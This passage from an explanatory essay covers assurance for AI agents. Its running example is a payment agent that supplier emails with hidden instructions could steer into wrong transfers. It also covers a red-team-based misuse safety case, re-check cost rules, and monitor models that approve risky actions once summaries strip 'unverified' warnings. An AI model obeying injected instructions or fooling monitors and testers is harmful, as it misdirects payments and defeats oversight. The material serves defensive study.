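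The people who write a safety case also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument, and keep them in the record. They can answer a defeater by showing that it doesn't apply, or by changing the system or the argument. Somebody must examine and consciously accept any doubts that remain.

A second team can write a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. For the payment system, this team would argue that hidden instructions cause more than 10 wrong payments a year. The team needs only one strong defeater, such as the fact that the planning agent opens links to pages the guardrail doesn't scan. The company could then stop the agent from opening links or have the guardrail scan the linked pages.

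Counting defeaters doesn't replace judging how serious each one is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that records how many defeaters have been resolved out of the total, such as 59|60. The notation doesn't show whether the remaining defeater is trivial, such as a misspelled heading, or dangerous, such as fuel next to a hot pipe. People can also ignore what is recorded. Officials signed the Nimrod's safety case with many risks still open, so a list of defeaters protects people only if an open entry can stop the approval.

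People who write AI safety cases already have to make this choice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a published example about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the example is that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The example records a defeater, or doubt, about the evidence for this claim but doesn't say how it would be resolved. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the top claim fails. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for "significant", so the people making the case have to choose one. The monitoring claim is also hard to support in principle, because a company's list of detected attacks leaves out any that it missed.

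### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help people with little expertise cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse such requests, checks inputs and outputs with classifiers, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report weaknesses. The top-level claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a set threshold.

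The developer pays a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards so that the developer can improve them, and measures how long the team takes to defeat them. The developer then estimates how many people would give up before they succeeded. The argument uses this estimate rather than the classifiers' miss rates. This method avoids a weakness of fixed test sets, because the red team chooses what to submit, as real users would.

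The developer calculates risk as the expected number of attempts a year, times the average chance of success, times the damage from each success. The result that matters is the uplift:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant.

Suppose the expected yearly damage is 2 units with no assistant, 10 with an unprotected assistant and 3 with a safeguarded one. The safety gain from the safeguards is 7 (10 minus 3), and the uplift is 1 (3 minus 2). If perfect safeguards would bring the expected damage back to 2, the residual hazard is also 1.

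Clymer and colleagues don't treat the first evaluation as permanent. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. Several claims therefore depend on what the developer notices and does while the assistant is in use:

| Claim | Main evidence in the case | Possible defeater |
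|---|---|---|
| The developer corrects problems within a month of identifying them | Its written policies | Nobody identifies the problem in time |
| The evaluations don't understate the risk over the next month | Red-team results and expert assessment | Outsiders find a weakness that the red team hasn't found |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments, and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them | An update or outage disables a classifier by accident |

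The developer's one-month response period starts when it identifies a problem, which may be some time after the safeguards fail and the danger begins. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues that used example figures, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a sudden, complete safeguard failure. A one-month response is therefore fast enough only if the developer notices the failure within about two months. Continuous red-teaming makes that likely but doesn't guarantee it.

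A written commitment is also weak evidence that a safeguard is running today. TRUSTe, for example, promised annual reviews but did not always carry them out. Signed records that each classifier ran, like those in Proof-of-Guardrail, would be stronger evidence for the last claim in the table.

At four points, the only evidence in the case is "expert assessment", including for the assumptions and the figures in the risk model. A real developer would have to record who made each assessment and on what basis, or readers would again have to accept a verdict without its evidence. The case also argues that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because language models didn't appear able to deceive testers reliably. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to repeat it for each new model.

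Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy and its figures highly uncertain. They also limit the argument to harms that take days or weeks of interaction with the assistant, since a developer probably couldn't respond to faster ones in time. A bank transfer takes seconds, so the company can't rely on finding and fixing a failed guardrail within a month, and its claim about timely response has to hold for every payment.

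## When a component should check again

The payment agent has its last chance to act on a doubt just before it pays. It could run another check then, but the company needs a way to decide which payments warrant one.

### A rule for checking again

Another check is worth running when the loss it prevents on average is larger than its cost:

q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that an item is bad even though it passed, q is the share of those bad items that the new check catches, L is the loss from acting on one such item, and c is the cost of running the check once.

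In the first supplier-email example, 1 in 9,891 passed emails is bad. If a second scanner catches 90% of these and costs 1 cent per email, L has to exceed $0.01 × 9,891 / 0.9, or about $110, for the scan to be worth running. The payment agent should scan again before it pays $500, but not before it pays $50. When 5% of incoming emails are bad, 1 in 189 passed emails is bad, and the threshold falls to about $2. With no guardrail and 0.1% bad emails, the threshold would be about $11, so the guardrail's pass lets the company make payments ten times as large without this scan.

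L is the amount the company can't get back, plus any other damage. If it recovers half of its wrong payments on average, the threshold doubles. The rule compares averages, so it suits a company that makes many payments, each of which it can afford to lose. A company should be more cautious about a single payment that could bankrupt it.

Factories face the same choice with deliveries of parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes quality expert W. Edwards Deming's rule that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either every part or none. Likewise, if every payment were for $500 and p and q never varied, the payment agent should scan all of them again.

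*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for a chain of agents. Its version multiplies the benefit of checking by the chance that the agent doesn't introduce an error of its own afterward. If the planning agent misreads 20% of invoices anyway, catching a bad email prevents a wrong payment only 80% of the time.

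They also calculate how errors build up in a long chain. If each agent adds a fresh error 1% of the time and nobody checks, the share of corrupted results climbs towards 100% as the chain grows. If each agent catches 90% of the errors it inherits, the share levels off at about 1.1%. Even catching only 10% holds it to about 9%. The mathematics and simulations assume independent errors, so real chains could do worse.

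### Measuring q on items that already passed

Unlike a vendor's catch rate, which usually covers all bad items, q covers only those the first check missed, and these tend to be harder to catch. In the earlier example of two checks with correlated misses, the scanner catches only 45% of what the guardrail missed, which raises the threshold from $110 to $220. If the scanner skips emails marked "passed", q is zero and no payment is large enough to justify running it.

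People show the same pattern. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands but only about 5% of those that auto mode had allowed. A company that used 13.6% for q would set its threshold well under half as high as it should be.

Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that several agents may rely on the same wrong source, so a large majority can reflect a single error. A company that rechecks only close votes would skip those cases.

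The second check can also stop working without anyone noticing. In Anand and Singh's model, a cheap check depends on a tool that sometimes breaks, and the component can only estimate the tool's condition from imperfect signals. The component should use the cheap check while the tool is probably healthy, then switch to an expensive independent reviewer, or to no check if the reviewer costs more than the loss it prevents. This pattern holds if the tool's failure doesn't change how often the agents make fresh errors. Without that condition, it failed in 9 of 500 randomly generated cases.

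### False alarms and the price of checking

A second check also blocks some good items. Let f be its false alarm rate on items that passed, and F the cost of one false alarm. The rule becomes

q × p × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

If the scanner blocks 1% of good invoices and a clerk spends $5 worth of time releasing each one, false alarms add about 5 cents to the cost of every scan. That raises the threshold from $110 to about $660.

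Fraud departments have long made this kind of calculation. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) adds the amounts of missed fraudulent transfers to the administrative cost of detection, and gives each transfer its own threshold. Amazon uses a related method for orders, which Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe in *FraudFox*. They compare the expected profit from passing an order with the expected profit from investigating it, and pass the order if its probability of fraud is below

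1 − (v × d − c) / (v × (m + d) + f).

In this formula, v is the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. The formula treats the profit on an honest order as lost if Amazon investigates it.

With a 10% margin, a 90% loss from fraud, $5 per investigation and $20 of lost goodwill, a $500 order is worth investigating only if the probability of fraud is above about 14%. If the investigator's time were the only cost, the figure would be about 1%. For a $20 order, the full formula gives about 68%. (The dollar costs are illustrative, and Butler and colleagues simplify the real system to a choice between two actions.)

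Checks that use language models can cost far more than a cent. *Sherlock* (2025) measured verifiers that increased the cost of producing an output by up to 53.2 times and the delay by up to 28.9 times. If the original step cost 1 cent, such a check could cost about 53 cents, which would put the threshold in the email example near $5,800, even without false alarms.

### Leaving the choice to an agent

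A company could let the planning agent decide when to check again, but models differ a lot in how well they do this. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with fully specified costs and probabilities, so the best decision could always be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The others did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

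In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test a partner before starting work. The test wasn't worth its fee in 32 of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for it in 29 of those and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all models, 61 had no expected benefit even before the fee. Some models also skipped useful tests, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of 42.

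Giving the models exact probabilities corrected some errors but introduced others. GPT-6 Luna, for example, fixed four of its six mistakes and made three new ones. A real planning agent would also have to estimate the costs and probabilities that Chu and Huang supplied. It is probably safer to calculate the threshold in ordinary code and have the agent follow it.

### Asking for more than a bare pass

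The planning agent can refuse any pass that doesn't come with a description of the guardrail's policy and coverage, instead of checking again. It could then check only the risks that the pass doesn't cover.

A component that passes on a check's result has to pass on its stated limits too. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) asked 11 language models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each action came with a note claiming that someone had authorised it. When the note marked the claim as unverified, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions. Without the marking, it approved 60%, nearly the same as when the note described the claim as verified (61%). Some other models approved almost everything even when the claim was marked as unverified.

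Ordinary summaries can remove the warning. Hu had one model summarise the notes and another store them in memory. Three monitors' approval rates for risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, although nobody had attacked the system. With a better summariser, the warning's wording survived 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In some outputs, the summariser had moved the warning away from the claim it qualified.

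Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims helped two of the models, but it made a third more vulnerable and caused a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Most of the 11 models are small and now dated, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, but didn't build such a system. In the payment system, ordinary software could read that field and withhold the payment tool if the status is missing.

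The company can also match an agent's privileges to the strength of its evidence. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, score each proposed action by how much it affects, how much extra access it needs, how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is. The score, along with policy and local law, places the action on one of six levels:

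| Level | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diagnostic query | Read and advise |
| 1 | Restarting a batch of servers | Prepare a draft that a person submits |
| 2 | Restarting one easily replaced service | Have it carried out after an automated policy check |
| 3 | Rolling back a software release | Have it carried out after several validators also review it |
| 4 | Changing firewall rules | Have it carried out after validators and people approve |
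| 5 | Deleting audit logs | Nothing |

A bare "passed" mark might similarly let the planning agent prepare a draft, while a pass that covers the attachments could allow small payments to accounts already on the approved list. A new account number would always go to a clerk. He and Yu acknowledge that the score can underestimate risk if some of an action's consequences are hidden.

### Random re-checks

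A company that never rechecks small payments learns nothing about how many of them are wrong. It can find out by rechecking a random sample of passed emails, regardless of payment amount. The share of rechecks that find a bad email estimates q × p, which is all the company needs to calculate its threshold.

Suppose the component scans 2,000 randomly chosen passed emails a year, for $20. If 5% of incoming emails are bad, it should find about ten that the guardrail missed. If 0.1% are bad, it will probably find none. If it finds none, the rule of three implies that q × p could still be as high as 0.15%, and the right threshold as low as $7. That rules out the $2 case, but establishing the $110 case would take about 33,000 re-checks that find no bad emails.

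To estimate the guardrail's miss rate, the company also needs to know how many bad emails the guardrail caught. If the company estimates from the random sample that 500 bad emails passed, and staff confirm that 4,500 of the blocked ones were bad, the miss rate is 500 / 5,000, or 10%. But this estimate includes only bad emails that the second check can detect, so some of the sampled emails should get the most thorough check available, such as a phone call to the supplier.

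Random re-checks also help when people adapt to the threshold. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to cluster just below the threshold for investigation, so their system gives confirmed outcomes near it more weight when it updates. Re-checking a random sample from below the company's own threshold would help reveal a similar shift.

Factory inspectors adjust their samples in much the same way. They may take smaller samples after ten deliveries in a row pass, and return to the normal size if a later sample contains too many defects.

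### Rebuilding a result independently

A relying party can also have someone else reproduce the result. The SLSA project describes rebuilders, independent parties that build software packages from the same source code on their own isolated computers. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file, anyone can compare the rebuilt package with the original. In the TanStack incident, the attack affected the project's own build process, so a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages. Rebuilding would not have exposed the malicious Red Hat packages this way, because the attackers had added their code to the source.

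A second agent could draft each payment from the original invoice and purchase order without seeing the first draft. The two drafts will rarely have identical wording, but software can compare their account numbers and amounts. This comparison would catch many errors that the first agent introduced. If the invoice contains the wrong account number, both drafts will contain it too, so the company would still need to check the number against an independent record.

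### Limits on irreversible actions

When the company can undo a mistake, it can afford to check less often. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the cost of checking after every k steps and returning to the last good point if the check fails:

cost = (n / k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

Here n is the number of steps, v is the work a check takes relative to one step, and ε is the chance that a step goes wrong. For 100 steps with a 1% error rate and a check that takes as much work as five steps, checking after every step brings the total work to the equivalent of 606 steps. The total is 153 when checking every 20 steps and 287 when checking only at the end.

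The calculation assumes a perfect check and a full return to the earlier state. The planning agent can therefore look up records, match invoices and write drafts with only occasional checks. It can't undo a completed transfer by returning to an earlier state, so the last check has to come before the transfer.

The company can also lower L. If it holds each payment to a new account for a day, it may be able to cancel a wrong one at little cost. If the payment agent can send at most $5,000 a day and staff review its payments every evening, a fault caught at the first review can cost no more than $5,000. These limits work even when nobody knows the guardrail's miss rate, but they delay some urgent payments.

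### Three proposals for agents

Three proposals from 2026 would replace a pass result alone with a fuller record of an agent's action: Li and Xia's trust-evidence envelope, He and Yu's certificates, and the action certificates in Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*.

| | Trust-evidence envelope | Sovereign Assurance Boundary | Proof-Carrying Agent Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record binds together | One action, its purpose and relying party, and signed statements from each organisation involved | One action, a hash of the evidence, the policy version, approvals, an expiry time and the identity allowed to act | One action, its destination and account, approvals, assumptions and outcome |
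| Who decides | The relying party, under its own policy | The organisation that owns the systems, through its policy and, for risky actions, its staff | The organisation that uses the agent |
| Tests so far | None | A prototype with simulated actions | 24 test cases, each repeated in four kinds of agent software |

Li and Xia consider an employee's agent that asks another organisation's service to do something. The service can authenticate the request, but it has no record of what the employee told the agent or what limits the employee set. They propose an evidence envelope that starts with a fixed description of the action. Each organisation then adds its own signed statements and can't overwrite anyone else's, so any disagreement stays visible. The relying party can accept the evidence, reject it, mark the case uncertain, or escalate it to whoever settles disputes.

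A compromised system could still sign a false account of what it did, so Li and Xia want important decisions to require either evidence from a second source or an effective way to challenge the record. They haven't built the system, but they propose a test in which the evaluator sets the correct answers beforehand. A system would fail a task if it missed any of four basic requirements, however well it scored on the rest.

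In He and Yu's design, the agent has no credentials and can only propose an action. A component called the airlock turns the proposal into a precise description, collects the required approvals and signs a certificate. Another component, the broker, holds the only route to the systems that carry out the action. Just before acting, the broker checks the certificate's signature, expiry time and policy version. It also checks whether anyone has revoked the certificate and whether the situation has changed since the airlock collected its evidence.

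The broker's check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds in the prototype, compared with 185 milliseconds for admission with a review by three validators. Because the check is so fast, the re-check rule favours running it almost every time. But it catches only problems such as forged, expired or outdated certificates, and can't detect false evidence supplied by a trusted source.

He and Yu ran 500 proposed actions through the prototype five times each, on one workstation. The system chose the same approval route as human experts 96.8% of the time and cut the need for human approval by 68.2%. Its unsafe admission rate was 0.4%, but He and Yu don't report that rate for simpler controls, so it isn't clear how much safety the certificates added.

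Wang addresses a different problem, that the same action can take many forms. Publishing a file might be a typed command in one agent and a tool call in another. Wang's certificate describes both in the same terms and follows the action through five points: the initial decision, the opening of the record, the agent's assumptions, any approval, and the outcome. "Proof" here means a record complete enough to reconstruct and recheck the decision later, not a mathematical proof that the action was safe.

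The certificate also records how much control an approval had over the action. Some systems can hold an action until a person approves it, while others are only notified after the action has happened. For an irreversible payment, whether the system could hold the payment matters more than whether it was marked "approved".

On Wang's test cases, the system chose the intended response every time, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules and 37.5% for a simple risk score. Leaving out information about where data was going and whose account the agent used lowered its score to 87.5%. Wang's company built the system and keeps the test cases private. With only 24 distinct cases, a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% on similar new ones. The system received only 51.6% of the records it expected from the agent software, because some of that software reports little until an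 action is over.

### Portable certificates or a check at the point of use

The main argument for portable certificates is cost. The SLSA project notes that few organisations can recheck every attestation for all the software they depend on, which is why verification summaries exist. If a thorough check of a supplier costs $5 and 40 customers each run it, they spend $200 in total. Sharing one certificate would cost $5 plus a little to check 40 signatures. But if the certificate is wrong, all 40 customers make the same mistake.

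Certificates can also protect privacy. Li and Xia give the example of a service that needs to know what an agent may do, but not the user's full prompt. But the privacy gain depends on who stores the records, because a central store of agents' actions could become a surveillance system. An outage of that store could also block otherwise unrelated organisations.

To interoperate, organisations need a shared file format and must also agree on what each field means, how to revoke a certificate and what to do when a service is unavailable. If they rely on one vendor's definitions, they may find it hard to leave that vendor. Li and Xia also expect uneven adoption, because the party that pays to produce the evidence may not be the one that benefits from it.

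A check at the point of use avoids much of this. The payment agent can ask the exact question it needs answered and get a current reply. But it needs access to the evidence, has to pay for the check each time, and may have to read text that could contain hidden instructions. The better choice depends on facts that the company can usually find out:

| Question | Favours a certificate | Favours a check at the point of use |
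|---|---|---|
| How many parties need the answer? | Many | One |
| Do they all need the same answer? | Yes | No |
| How quickly can the answer change? | Over months | Within minutes |
| Who can examine the evidence? | Mainly the issuer | The relying party |
| What does a fresh check cost? | A lot compared with the loss it prevents | Little compared with that loss |

A certificate therefore suits checking whether a supplier is a registered company, since many customers need the same slowly changing answer. A company that is about to pay an invoice should check its own records to see whether it has already paid it. He and Yu's design combines the two approaches by using a certificate for the more demanding review and having the broker quickly check anything that may have changed. None of the three proposals' tests compares certificates with point-of-use checks on the same tasks, so the trade-off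 between them remains a matter of judgement.

### Who bears the loss

A fuller record can help establish who made a mistake, but not who has to pay for it. Wang's certificate names the person who requested the action, the owners of the policy and the software, anyone who approved it, and the final authority. Li and Xia state that their envelope can't determine fault or a remedy, which depend on the law, contracts and whoever has the authority to settle the dispute. A valid signature on a wrong pass therefore doesn't by itself entitle the company to compensation from the guardrail's vendor.

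Unless a contract clearly says otherwise, the company should use its whole loss as L when it applies the re-check rule. If the vendor agrees to reimburse 80% of losses from missed emails, the company's share falls to 20%, and its threshold rises from $110 to $550. The total loss from a wrong payment is unchanged, but the company has less reason to prevent it. The vendor could restore that incentive by making reimbursement conditional on a second scan of every payment above $110.
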